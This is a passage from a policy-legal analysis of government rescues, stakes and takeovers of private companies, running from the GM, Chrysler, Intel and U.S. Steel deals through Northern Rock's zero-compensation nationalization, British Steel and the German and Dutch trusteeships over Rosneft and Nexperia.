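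GM's treatment of its creditors is harder to defend as equal. It owed about $27 billion to bondholders and about $20 billion to the union health trust, both unsecured. The bondholders shared 10 percent of the new company and rights to buy more, while the trust got 17.5 percent plus $9 billion in notes and preferred stock. The government's best defense is that the new company needed its workers' cooperation but nothing more from the bondholders.

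The Indiana funds also argued that a carmaker was not a "financial institution", so TARP could not pay for the rescue. This was a serious point, because Congress had just failed to pass a bill for carmakers. The courts never decided the question, holding that the funds lacked standing because the loans had not injured them. The Supreme Court refused to delay the Chrysler sale, which closed on June 10, 2009. In December it vacated the appeals court's ruling in favor of the sale and ordered the appeal dismissed as moot.

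### When a condition on aid becomes coercion

Chrysler had 3,298 dealers and had proposed cutting the number to 2,005 over four years, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. In bankruptcy it ended 789 dealers' contracts at once. Auto Dealer Today reports that these were about a quarter of its dealers but made only 14 percent of its sales, and that their lawyer said the government owed them about $1 billion. Outside bankruptcy, state franchise laws would have protected the dealers.

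Judge Dyk's 2014 opinion in *A & D Auto Sales* let the dealers' claims continue. He wrote that the government usually need not pay for losses that are a side effect of its actions toward someone else. It may have to pay for a loss it intends if the company that inflicts the loss is acting as its agent, or if it coerced the company rather than persuaded it.

Earlier cases show the difference between coercion and persuasion. After the Second World War, the United States mistakenly sold military equipment to a buyer, then asked the Philippines, which American troops had just liberated, to stop him from exporting it. A court found that the Philippines could not resist this pressure and held that there had been a taking. In another case, Congress offered states grants to restrict cigarette sales to minors, and California banned many vending machines. The court reasoned that Congress had provided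 the bait, "but California decided to bite", and the owner of some of the machines got no compensation.

Dyk listed several questions for the trial. Had the government insisted on the terminations, and had it targeted the dealers? Would the terminations have happened anyway? Did the companies need the money to survive, and had the government helped create the circumstances that made them need it?

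Evidence at trial showed that Chrysler had picked the dealers itself and had been trying to shrink its network for years. The Treasury had also offered Chrysler $750 million toward an orderly closure as an alternative, which the court treated as evidence that the decision was voluntary. But funded liquidation was a poor alternative for Chrysler. The stronger evidence for the government is that Chrysler had been in trouble since before the recession and had asked for help.

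The appeals court affirmed in December 2020 on a narrower ground. It held that the dealers had not proved their contracts had any value for the government to take, because without the rescue a bankruptcy trustee would have ended every dealer's contract. It did not address coercion. The carmakers would have had an even harder case, since Judge Dyk thought the loan agreements they had signed might well bar a takings claim.

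### Stakes in companies that were not collapsing

In August 2025 Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, announced that the government would acquire 9.9 percent of its common stock for $8.9 billion. This made the government Intel's largest shareholder. Strada's *The Shareholder President* calls the deal unprecedented because there was no emergency, no authorizing legislation and no timeline for selling the shares. The money came from existing commitments, mostly under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip factories. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

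The government got more specific powers at U.S. Steel through a golden share, which carries vetoes or other rights far beyond its size. It required the share as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company in June 2025. The share reportedly gives the government a permanent say over moving the company's legal home abroad, reducing planned investment or relocating jobs. That September, according to press reports, the administration threatened to use the share when U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, and the company dropped the plan. The Treasury never claimed a comparable power over GM's plants, even when it owned 61 percent of GM's shares.

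In its deal with the rare earth company MP Materials, the Defense Department received stock and warrants that could give it 15 percent of the company. It also agreed to guarantee a minimum price for some of MP's output and to buy the magnets MP planned to make, so the government's purchases and price guarantee affect the profits it shares in as an owner.

None of these deals rests on a statute that mentions taking shares. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* finds that the administration is probably relying on broad wording in two laws, the CHIPS Act and the Defense Production Act:

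- For Intel, the CHIPS Act authorizes "financial assistance", and the Commerce Department may make contracts on terms it considers appropriate.
- For U.S. Steel, section 721 of the Defense Production Act allows "any agreement or condition" that reduces the security risk of a foreign takeover.
- For MP Materials, Title III of the same act, which the company's filings cited, is similarly broad.

When Congress wanted the Development Finance Corporation, which invests abroad, to be able to buy minority stakes, it said so explicitly in the law creating the agency. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 may also prevent agencies from acquiring majority stakes without specific legislation, but the government's stake in Intel is only 9.9 percent.

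In 2022 the Senate did not adopt a proposal to make the Commerce Department take shares or warrants from companies that received CHIPS grants. This is weaker evidence against the Intel deal than the rejected amendment of 1947 was against Truman. That amendment would have allowed seizures, while the 2022 proposal would have required the stakes, and a senator could have opposed it but still wanted the department to have the choice. A better objection, based on Wheeler's reasoning about AIG, is that a power to give money for factories does not obviously include a power to ask for part of the company in return.

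### Whether Intel really consented

Intel's board agreed to the deal shortly after President Trump called for its chief executive to resign over alleged ties to China. Judged by Dyk's questions, the deal looks worse for the government than the Chrysler rescue, because a President who threatens a company's management helps create the pressure on it. The government was also offering money it had already promised.

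If Intel would have received the $8.9 billion without issuing shares, its shareholders gave up 9.9 percent of the company unnecessarily. But Intel had delayed its factory in Ohio, and according to Lawfare it is plausible that the company could not meet the terms of its grants, in which case the government might have been able to reclaim money it had already paid. The deal sped up the payments and released Intel from most of its obligations under the grants, as far as the law allowed. If Intel could not have met those obligations, it made a good bargain, and the public gave up a claim to new factories in exchange for shares.

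A court may never have to choose between these accounts. A company that has agreed to a deal is unlikely to sue over it, and after the AIG ruling its shareholders would struggle to sue in its place, because the claim over newly issued shares generally belongs to the company. Lawfare predicts that someone will eventually sue if the government routinely demands shares in return for permits or contracts, but says that the government could avoid the courts by being more selective.

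Strada is more concerned about what happens after the purchase. The President now oversees Intel's regulators while holding a stake in the company. The value of that stake reflects on him politically, and he could order an agency to drop an investigation that might lower the share price. The same conflict existed at GM, but the Treasury had promised to stay out of running the company and to sell its shares. By late 2025 the administration was instead taking stakes in more companies, including the miners Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals.

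Even if Congress passes the DPA Modernization Act, its requirement to seek a sale of shares would not cover the Intel stake, which the government bought with money from other programs.

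## Nationalization of British banks and the price paid to shareholders

In February 2008 Britain took the existing shares of a bank, Northern Rock, from about 150,000 small shareholders and several investment funds, and in the end paid them nothing. The American government instead received newly issued shares when it rescued AIG and General Motors.

In a nationalization of this kind, Parliament gives ministers the power to transfer a company's shares compulsorily, and ministers make an order that moves every share to the state at a stated time. The company keeps its debts, contracts and customers. The former shareholders have only a claim to compensation, so the main dispute is usually about the price.

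### Three ways to take over a bank

Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, relied heavily on borrowing from the financial markets. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace the loans falling due. On September 13 the BBC reported that the bank had asked for emergency help, and within days savers withdrew £4.45 billion, nearly a fifth of its retail deposits. By the end of the year the Bank of England had lent it about £27 billion, and the Treasury had given guarantees of about £29 billion.

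By February 2008 only two private proposals remained, one from a consortium led by Virgin and one from the bank's managers. Both needed continued public support. Under Virgin's proposal, taxpayers would have shared the investors' gains only if the business became worth at least £2.7 billion, according to the High Court of Justice's *SRM Global Master Fund LP v The Commissioners of Her Majesty's Treasury* (2009). The government preferred to keep all the gains, since it was bearing the risk anyway. Parliament passed the Banking (Special Provisions) Act on February 21, and the Treasury took every share at the start of the next day.

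The government used the same act to split another mortgage lender, Bradford & Bingley, in September 2008. It took the shares and sold the branches and about £20 billion of savings accounts to the Spanish bank Santander for £612 million. Savings accounts are debts a bank owes its customers, so Santander also needed cash to match them. The Treasury and the industry's deposit insurance scheme provided most of it. The state kept the mortgages, which no buyer wanted at an acceptable price.

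From late 2008 the government bought new shares in Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), a much larger bank, but it never compulsorily took the existing ones. Existing shareholders could have bought the first batch of new ordinary shares themselves, but hardly any did, because the market price had fallen below the offer price. The state's stake peaked at 84.4 percent, according to the UK government's *Government completes exit from NatWest*. Like AIG's shareholders, the old RBS shareholders kept a small part of their company.

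### Valuing a bank without its public support

Under the 2008 act, an independent valuer had to decide what the shares were worth without public support. For Northern Rock, this no-aid valuation had five steps:

1. Value the shares immediately before the transfer, at the end of February 21, 2008.
2. Assume that the Bank of England and the Treasury have withdrawn all their financial assistance.
3. Assume that they will provide no more, apart from the central bank's ordinary dealings in the money markets.
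4. Assume that the bank cannot continue in business and is in administration, an insolvency procedure in which an outsider runs a company for its creditors.
5. Estimate what the assets would fetch, pay the creditors, then the holders of preference shares, and divide anything left among the ordinary shareholders.

A bank can be solvent on paper and still be worthless under these assumptions. Suppose a bank owns £100 million of mortgages. It owes £72 million to savers and bondholders and £24 million to the central bank, which can demand its money at any time. On paper, the shareholders have £4 million. The borrowers are reliable, but they will take 20 years to repay, and a buyer who has to find cash this week offers only £80 million for the mortgages.

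To repay the central bank, the bank must sell £30 million of mortgages for £24 million. It then has £70 million of mortgages and £72 million of debts, so the shares are worth nothing, even though no borrower has missed a payment.

Northern Rock had even less capital to absorb losses. In February 2008 its books showed assets of £106.31 billion and shareholders' funds of £1.63 billion, according to the Upper Tribunal's *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011). It owed the Bank of England £25.28 billion. If it had repaid that debt by selling assets at just over 6 percent below their book value, the loss would have used up the shareholders' funds.

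The valuer, Andrew Caldwell, set the compensation for Northern Rock's shareholders at zero in 2010. More than 440 former shareholders appealed, and the result depended largely on the meaning of the word "withdrawn". Caldwell took it to mean that Northern Rock had already repaid the Bank of England in cash, by selling assets just before the transfer. Harbinger, an investment firm with an interest in the preference shares, proposed two other readings.

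On one reading, the Bank of England had demanded its money but not yet received it, so an administrator could sell the mortgages slowly, perhaps over five years, for much better prices. On the other reading, Northern Rock had repaid the loans by handing over mortgages at their book value. In the example, the shareholders keep up to £4 million on the first reading, depending on the costs of the administration, and the full £4 million on the second.

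Caldwell replied that the Bank of England was entitled to cash and that an unpaid loan was still assistance. The tribunal agreed and upheld the zero valuation.

His reading fits the word better, but it is hard on the shareholders. If the Bank of England had refused to lend in September 2007, Northern Rock would have gone into administration, and its savers and bondholders would have had to wait for their money. Nobody would have needed £25 billion in cash at the start. A slow sale seems closer to what would have happened without public help, though it might still have left the shareholders with nothing, since an administration is expensive and creditors can claim interest while they wait.

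Bradford & Bingley's valuer also awarded shareholders nothing in 2010. The bank had received much less emergency lending before its nationalization, so the assumption that it would get no future help mattered more. Without that help, it would have failed, and the valuer found that creditors' claims would have left nothing for shareholders.

### The shareholders' argument

Northern Rock's shareholders had challenged the assumptions in court before Caldwell finished his work. They relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property and requires a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights. They did not challenge the nationalization itself. Their argument ran roughly as follows:

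1. Northern Rock's assets exceeded its debts, and its regulator had called it solvent. The stock market valued it at about £379 million just before the nationalization.
2. It had only a temporary shortage of cash, which was partly the fault of a slow central bank and a lax regulator.
3. The Bank of England could reasonably be expected to go on lending until the shortage passed. Northern Rock was paying extra interest and fees for the help.
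4. Someone who saves another person's perishable goods deserves a reward but does not become their owner.
5. The government expected to get its loans back and make a profit on the sale of the bank.
6. By ignoring the public support, the assumptions therefore gave the state value that belonged to the shareholders. A fair scheme would have let the valuer decide for himself how much the support mattered.

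The High Court of Justice rejected this argument in February 2009. It found that Northern Rock was solvent only on paper, because it could not pay its debts on time without public loans.

Northern Rock also had no right to the loans. Since the banking crisis of 1973 to 1976, 31 British banks had failed, and the central bank had acted as lender of last resort only four times before it helped Northern Rock. The judges added that even if shareholders could reasonably have expected more help, taxpayers did not have to pay them for value that depended on that help.

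The judges accepted for the sake of argument that the shareholders might be able to prove regulatory failures. But they held the managers primarily responsible for the collapse, and said the regulators' duties were to depositors and the financial system. They also reasoned that taxpayers could keep any profit because they would bear any losses.

The Court of Appeal dismissed the shareholders' appeal that July. It held that judges should intervene in an economic decision like this only if it was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". According to Maitland Chambers' summary, *SRM Global Master Fund LP v Treasury Commisioners (2009)*, the court also found that nobody had shown that regulatory failings were an effective cause of the bank's difficulties.

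In *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously declared the shareholders' complaint inadmissible. The judges accepted that a state can take property without compensation only in exceptional circumstances. But they thought the British scheme did not rule out compensation, because the valuer could still count all of the bank's assets.

They also emphasized moral hazard, the danger that people take more risks when they expect someone else to cover the losses. If Northern Rock's shareholders had profited from the rescue, managers and shareholders at other banks might have relied on the same treatment.

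The courts had good answers to most of these premises. The market price, for instance, is poor evidence of what the bank was worth without help, because buyers were betting on more help. RAB, one of the funds that sued, bought 1.64 million shares after the Treasury had announced how it would calculate compensation. The comparison with perishable goods fails because a single rescue was not enough. Northern Rock still could not survive without public loans after receiving them for five months.

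The claim that the assumptions left the outcome open is less convincing. On Caldwell's reading, the bank had to raise about £25 billion in a frozen market, and a discount of about 6 percent was enough to wipe out the shares. It was therefore very likely from the start that shareholders would be awarded nothing.

The moral hazard argument also looks weaker after the rescue of RBS, whose shareholders kept some of their investment even though their bank needed far more capital than Northern Rock. The High Court thought the later rescues were irrelevant to whether Northern Rock's compensation scheme was fair. That seems legally correct, but bank managers would have noticed that the two groups of shareholders were treated differently.

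All shareholders received the same treatment, whether they had bought their shares years earlier or during the crisis. The High Court expressed sympathy for small investors whose shares were part of their pensions. Dennis Grainger, a former Northern Rock employee and the first-named applicant in the European case, was still petitioning the prime minister in 2020.

### What taxpayers got back

In 2010 the government split Northern Rock into a bank that held savings and some of the better mortgages, and a company that held the rest. It put £1.4 billion into the new bank and sold it to Virgin Money at the start of 2012 for £747 million, plus later payments that did not cover the difference. A state company, UK Asset Resolution, managed the other mortgages along with Bradford & Bingley's. It initially owed the government £48.7 billion, repaid the debt over the next decade, and completed its last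 big sale in 2021 with money left over.

The shareholders had therefore been largely right that the mortgages would repay the loans. The valuers could still have been right too, because the mortgages were worth more to an owner who could wait ten years, and only the state was willing to fund the wait. In the example, the £4 million exists only if someone lends the bank £24 million until the borrowers repay. No-aid valuation assigns the £4 million to that lender. The judge in the AIG case used similar reasoning in awarding the shareholders no damages.

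RBS, whose parent company had renamed itself NatWest, was the last of the rescued banks to leave public ownership. The government sold its final shares on May 30, 2025. It had put in £45.5 billion and got back £34.98 billion, a loss of about £10.5 billion.

This figure makes the investment look better than it was, because the receipts include £3.78 billion in separate fees for insuring some of the bank's loans against losses and promising it extra capital. Without those fees, the government lost about £14.3 billion on the shares. Neither figure includes the interest on money the state had tied up for as long as 17 years. The government argues that a collapse would have cost far more, which is very plausible, but this does not show that the state paid the right price for its shares.

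### Standing powers under the Banking Act 2009

Parliament had let the Treasury use the main power in the 2008 act for only a year. The Banking Act 2009 replaced the earlier act with permanent powers over failing banks. The Bank of England can sell a failing bank to a private buyer or move its business to a temporary "bridge bank" that the central bank owns, and the Treasury can nationalize the failing bank. A later law added the power to write down a bank's debts or convert them into shares, so that its creditors help pay for the rescue.

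The authorities can use these powers only if a bank is failing or likely to fail and nothing else is reasonably likely to save it. Nationalization must also be necessary to deal with a serious threat to the financial system, or to protect the public interest after the Treasury has given the bank financial help.

The act lets officials take over a failing bank without asking Parliament for a new law during a bank run. In March 2023 the Bank of England used it to sell the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC for £1 over a single weekend. The act also requires any bank that the state takes over to be valued as if it had no state aid. Investors can now know these terms before they buy shares in a British bank, as RAB could in February 2008, so future shareholders will find it harder to argue that they expected better terms.

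### British Steel since 2025

These powers cover banks, so ministers needed new laws when they wanted to keep a steelworks open. British Steel operates the country's last two blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe in Lincolnshire. The Chinese company Jingye bought the business for £70 million in 2020. In March 2025 it began a consultation on closing the plant, saying it was losing £700,000 a day. A blast furnace is very difficult to restart once cold, so ministers had little time to negotiate.

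On April 12, 2025, Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in one day. This gave ministers the statutory authority that Truman lacked when he ordered the seizure of the steel mills. The act let them direct British Steel's operations and secure its raw materials while Jingye remained the legal owner, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. In practice, this arrangement closely resembled the American wartime seizures.

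By May 2026 the government had provided £484 million in working capital. Legit.ng's *British Steel Nationalisation Sparks Compensation Battle with Chinese Firm* reports that the National Audit Office put the cost of keeping the plant open at about £1.3 million a day. That is nearly twice the loss Jingye had claimed, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Talks with Jingye failed, and Parliament passed a nationalization act that became law on July 15, 2026. The state took over the next day. The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026) covers transfers of either a steel company's shares or its property. Ministers made the "British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations", whose title suggests they took the business and left Jingye with its shares. The regulations took effect before Parliament had seen them. In Westminster Brief's *British Steel*,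 the minister Blair McDougall apologizes for this and cites commercial and diplomatic sensitivities.

The government promised draft compensation rules for autumn 2026, with an independent assessor to decide "what, if any, is payable". Jingye called the compensation on offer "virtually zero" and began consultations under the Britain-China investment treaty (Global Times, *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization*, 2026). On August 25 it was still demanding compensation for all its losses (Arnoldi, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*, 2026).

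A valuation that assumes no state aid would probably give Jingye very little for a business that loses money every day. But Jingye has an argument that Northern Rock's shareholders lacked, because Northern Rock had asked for its loans, while Jingye was preparing to close the furnaces when the state stepped in. Its position resembles that of Penn Central's creditors, who wanted to sell the railroad's assets but had to let it keep running at a loss.

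Suppose Jingye could have raised £300 million by closing the works in April 2025 and selling the land, stock and equipment, after paying for redundancies and cleanup. If an assessor valued the same assets in July 2026 and deducted the government's £484 million as a debt, Jingye would get nothing, because of fifteen months of production it had not wanted. It would be fairer to ignore both the public money and the losses it covered, and to pay Jingye what a closure would have raised. That could still be very little, since cleaning up an old steelworks is expensive. Arbitrators would apply the treaty's own standard of compensation, so they might award Jingye something even if the British assessor awarded nothing.

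## Trusteeship over foreign-owned companies from Rosneft Deutschland to Nexperia

Britain directed British Steel for fifteen months while its Chinese owner kept the shares, then nationalized the business. Germany has controlled the subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft since September 2022 through a trusteeship, under which the owners keep their shares but lose their voting rights.

The sole owner of a German limited company can choose and instruct its managers, collect its profits and sell its shares. Reed Smith's *German fiduciary administration over Rosneft subsidiaries confirmed by top court* (2023) explains that Rosneft remained the legal owner under the 2022 order but lost its voting rights. These passed to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy and other networks. The regulator could appoint and dismiss managers, who needed its consent to dispose of company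 assets. As trustee, it could not sell Rosneft's shares, and it could transfer the subsidiaries' assets only to preserve the value of the business. The subsidiaries paid for the trusteeship, so Rosneft indirectly bore the cost.

### Gazprom Germania

Germany had first used trusteeship on Gazprom Germania, a gas trading and storage company owned by Russia's state-controlled Gazprom. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Gazprom handed the company to a little-known Russian firm, which ordered its liquidation. On April 4 the German government made the Bundesnetzagentur the company's trustee under foreign trade law.

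The trustee could stop the liquidation, but the company still depended on Russian gas. In May Russia imposed sanctions on the company and cut off its supplies, forcing it to buy replacement gas at much higher prices. The government lent it billions of euros, renamed it SEFE (Securing Energy for Europe) and nationalized it in November, ending the trusteeship after about seven months.

### The test for Rosneft's subsidiaries

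Section 17 of Germany's Energy Security Act allows a trusteeship under three conditions:

1. The company, directly or through affiliates, operates critical energy infrastructure.
2. There is a concrete danger that without a trusteeship it will stop doing its part in the energy supply.
3. This threatens the security of supply.

The measure must also be proportionate, and each order can last at most six months. Rosneft's holding companies challenged the first order, and the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) dismissed their case on March 14, 2023. Its judgment, *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über inländische Tochterunternehmen des Rosneft-Konzerns*, sets out how each condition applied.

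The two subsidiaries, Rosneft Deutschland and RN Refining & Marketing, had stakes in three refineries and almost 12 percent of Germany's refining capacity. The most important refinery was PCK in Schwedt, which supplies the northeast of the country and Berlin's airport. The owners argued that their subsidiaries did not operate PCK, but the court treated each shareholder as an operator because the refinery company only processed oil for its shareholders, who made the main decisions together.

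On the second condition, the government pointed to two dangers. In March 2022 Rosneft Deutschland had told the economics ministry that its bank and other partners were refusing to deal with it even where sanctions allowed them to, and that it might become insolvent. In August the ministry heard that Rosneft wanted its German subsidiary to pay for oil up to six months in advance. At about €300 million a month, paying six months ahead would have taken €1.8 billion, all the cash Rosneft Deutschland had.

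The ministry feared another collapse like Gazprom Germania's, so it issued the order without hearing the owners first. The court accepted this because even a short notice period could have given the owners time to strip the companies of their assets. On the third condition, it found that a stoppage at Schwedt would endanger heating, ambulances and fire services.

The test for trusteeship requires only a low probability of failure because energy supply matters so much, according to the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's press release, *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über deutsche Rosneft-Töchter ist rechtmäßig* (2023). Witnesses from the companies thought the problems were manageable, but the court did not require the ministry to take that risk.

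Rosneft also claimed that the government's real aim was an oil embargo that no law authorized. In December 2022 the trustee had told the subsidiaries to stop buying Russian crude from the new year. The court replied that the ministry had discussed a trusteeship more than two months before Germany declared that it would give up Russian pipeline oil. The timing supports the court's view of the motive, but the voting rights still let the government achieve through a company instruction what might otherwise have required a new law.

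### From six months to no end date

The government extended the trusteeship in March 2023, again that September, and then every six months until 2026. Rosneft also challenged an extension in court. In Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Vorlage geschwärzter Unterlagen; Verlängerung der Treuhandverwaltung* (2023), the judges ordered the government to produce unredacted copies of consultants' reports, including one on whether rail tank cars could make up for lost production at Schwedt.

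In October 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft. American sanctions generally extend to companies in which a sanctioned firm owns at least half the shares, so the German subsidiaries were exposed even though a German agency held the votes. Berlin negotiated an exemption for them, according to AFP's *Allemagne*, but the head of the refinery's works council said that Microsoft and Honeywell, which supplied it with software, had already announced they were pulling out. The trusteeship was meant to reassure business partners, but three years later Rosneft's remaining ownership was still driving them away.

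On February 27, 2026, the government replaced the renewals with an open-ended order under section 6a of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act. The trusteeship can continue as long as EU sanctions bar a company from transactions and this creates, for example, a risk that Germany cannot meet essential demand (Bundesnetzagentur, *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH*). Rosneft's challenge reached the court on March 30 (osna.fm, *Rosneft Sues German Government Over Control of PCK Refinery*). By October the case was on hold (*Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt*, 2026).

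The refinery is still running. In 2023 it replaced Russian crude with oil from Kazakhstan, but that oil came through a Russian pipeline. Russia stopped the flow in May 2026, citing technical reasons, and the refinery now relies more on the ports of Rostock and Gdansk. It needs a better pipeline from Rostock, but because of Rosneft's stake, the EU has refused to let Germany pay €400 million toward it.

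The German government argues that the trusteeship prevents the Kremlin from benefiting. That is true while the trusteeship lasts, but a better pipeline would also make Rosneft's shares more valuable once it ended. Michael Kellner, a Green member of parliament, concluded in MOZ's *PCK Erdölraffinerie Schwedt* that Germany should have expropriated Rosneft at once. According to AFP, the government does not want to expropriate the company because it fears Russian reprisals.

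### Nexperia in the autumn of 2025

Rosneft Deutschland's refineries are in Germany, but Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, did much of its production in China. Its owner, Wingtech Technology, is also based there. Nexperia makes simple chips that cost a few cents each and that carmakers use in huge numbers. It made silicon wafers in Europe and sent about 70 percent of them to China, mainly to a plant in Dongguan, where workers cut them into chips and packaged them.

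On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952, a Cold War law on emergency supplies. His order barred Nexperia from making significant changes to its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for a year, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026). The government feared that the company's technology and production would move to China, which could leave Europe without Nexperia's chips in an emergency. The order did not remove Wingtech's voting rights.

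In a separate case, Nexperia's European executives asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes within companies, to investigate how Nexperia was run. On October 1 the chamber suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech. It confirmed the suspension on October 7 and put Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. The judges saw good reason to doubt Zhang's conduct, partly because Nexperia was buying wafers from another company he controlled.

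On October 4 China's commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain products. The Dutch government did not announce its own order until October 12. Later that month the Chinese operations stopped following instructions from Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* reports that Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorized bank accounts. In late October headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant.

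Carmakers soon ran short of chips, because they have to test and approve a replacement for even the simplest one. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. After talks between the two governments, China eased its export ban in November, and Karremans suspended his order on November 19.

The order was meant to keep chips available, but it helped cause a shortage. The Dutch government could reply, perhaps rightly, that Europe would have lost the chips for good if production had moved to China, but Karremans had chosen a measure that China could answer within days.

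Wingtech did not get its votes back in November, because the Enterprise Chamber's measures did not depend on the minister's order. In February 2026 the chamber ruled that the measures would stay in force during a formal investigation of Nexperia.

### Why the votes did not reach Dongguan

The new managers had clear formal authority over the Chinese plants because they controlled the Dutch company, which owned all or nearly all of each Chinese subsidiary and could normally replace its directors. But a new director in Dongguan would have needed Chinese officials to register him, banks to accept his signature and employees to obey him. If they refused, he would have had to ask a Chinese court to help him carry out a policy that the Chinese government opposed.

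Each side could stop the other's work, since the Nijmegen headquarters could withhold wafers and the Chinese plants could withhold finished chips. This should have encouraged a settlement, but the Chinese operations used the time to become independent. They have been testing wafers from Chinese suppliers. After their employees lost access to company accounts in March 2026, they built a new business software system and reconnected to major customers, according to *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Nexperia says it no longer controls the Chinese operations.

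The two countries' courts have since issued conflicting orders. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three executives in a Dongguan court for helping to carry out the Dutch measures, seeking 8 billion yuan (more than €1 billion). In August the court froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, so Nexperia cannot sell or restructure them without the court's consent.

In November Nexperia told Wingtech that it was suing in Amsterdam for $2 billion, accusing Wingtech and others of building a rival supply chain in China. On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Dutch officials could presumably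 collect the penalties from Wingtech's European assets, but those are mostly Nexperia itself.

Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* reports that the court-appointed managers have proposed splitting Nexperia. Wingtech would keep the Chinese operations, and outside investors would take a majority of the rest, leaving Wingtech a minority stake. This would largely make the existing division official. Wingtech refused, accusing the managers of discriminating against Chinese investors and never seriously considering the return of its majority.

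A trusteeship can thus give a government control of the parent company but not of its foreign factories, staff or stock. The same limit would apply to the foreign units of AI developers. Germany had less trouble with Rosneft because the refineries and their workers were on its own territory. Russia could close the pipeline but could not order refinery employees to ignore the trustee.

### Whether an endless trusteeship is expropriation

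Rosneft called the 2022 order a "forced expropriation", according to Verfassungsblog's *Rosneft am Ende?* (2023), and Wingtech now says much the same of the managers' conduct. The argument is that a share is valuable because its owner can vote, claim profits and sell it. A trusteeship takes away the vote. If sanctions or a legal dispute also block the profits, and few people want to buy shares without votes, the owner is left with only legal title and the state has the company without paying for it.

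In 2023 the German court ruled that the order was not an expropriation under the constitution, because Rosneft kept its shares. The order only limited what Rosneft could do with them, and the court found the limit proportionate, so the state owed no compensation. The court also found no expropriation under a 1989 investment treaty between West Germany and the Soviet Union, which still applies to Russia. Under that treaty, a measure can amount to expropriation even if the owner keeps the title, but only if it removes the owner's essential powers for more than a temporary period and leaves little beyond formal ownership. The court held that six months was too short to meet this test, and it attributed Rosneft's difficulty in collecting profits to EU sanctions that were already in force.

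These answers depend heavily on the six-month limit, which no longer applies. The court said that judges reviewing an extension must also count the time under earlier orders, and that a long enough total could exceed what the law allows. The trusteeship has now lasted more than four years.

Suppose a company is worth €1 billion and earns €50 million a year that it cannot pay out. After four years its shares represent €1.2 billion. The owner gets all of this back if the trusteeship ends then, having lost only the use of the money, but loses the whole company if the trusteeship never ends. A judge who reviews a single six-month order sees only a short delay, even if the orders eventually add up to a total loss.

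Rosneft might struggle to get compensation even if it won this argument. The Energy Security Act compensates only owners protected by the constitution's property clause. The clause does not protect a Russian company, and the court doubted whether it protected Rosneft's Luxembourg subsidiary, because states controlled most of the shares in the subsidiary's ultimate parent. The treaty therefore looks like the better route for the Russian holding company, but the Luxembourg subsidiary cannot use it.

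Rosneft has a fairly strong case that the trusteeship has lasted too long, but a weaker one that it caused the company's losses, since sanctions would probably keep most of the profits from reaching Russia even if Rosneft regained its voting rights. Wingtech can point to clearer harm. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 fell by more than 90 percent from a year earlier, and its auditor could not verify 57 percent of its assets, most of them in parts of Nexperia that it cannot access. Wingtech's shares lost more than 70 percent of their value in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

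The Dutch court could answer that it is protecting Nexperia from its chief executive while it investigates, as it might do in a dispute between Dutch owners. This is a good reason to suspend Wingtech's votes temporarily, but it would not justify permanently reducing Wingtech to a minority shareholder without its consent unless Wingtech received a fair price.

### Russia's temporary managers

On April 25, 2023, six weeks after the German ruling, President Putin signed a decree that let Russia's federal property agency take over management of assets belonging to owners from "unfriendly" countries. He immediately applied it to the Russian power companies of Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper, which the German government had rescued and nationalized a few months earlier. In July he added Baltika, the brewer owned by Denmark's Carlsberg, and the Russian operations of the French food company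 Danone.

The Kremlin presented the decree as a response to Western measures against Russian assets and stressed that the owners kept their title. Much as under the German order, the owners lost their voting rights and received no payment. Fortum wrote off its Russian business, and Carlsberg's chief executive said that Russia had stolen Baltika.

The German government had to show a danger to the energy supply and defend its evidence in court, while the Russian decree allowed a takeover simply as retaliation. Danone and Carlsberg are poor examples of retaliation in kind, because neither France nor Denmark had put a comparable Russian company under trusteeship. Carlsberg had announced a deal to sell Baltika only weeks before Putin's order, which suggests that the Kremlin also wanted to decide who got the business and on what terms.

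Both companies left Russia in 2024 by selling to buyers the government accepted, and Danone reportedly took a steep discount. The right to sell is one of the few powers an owner keeps under a trusteeship, but its value here depended on the price the state would allow.

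## Takeovers and special management shares in China

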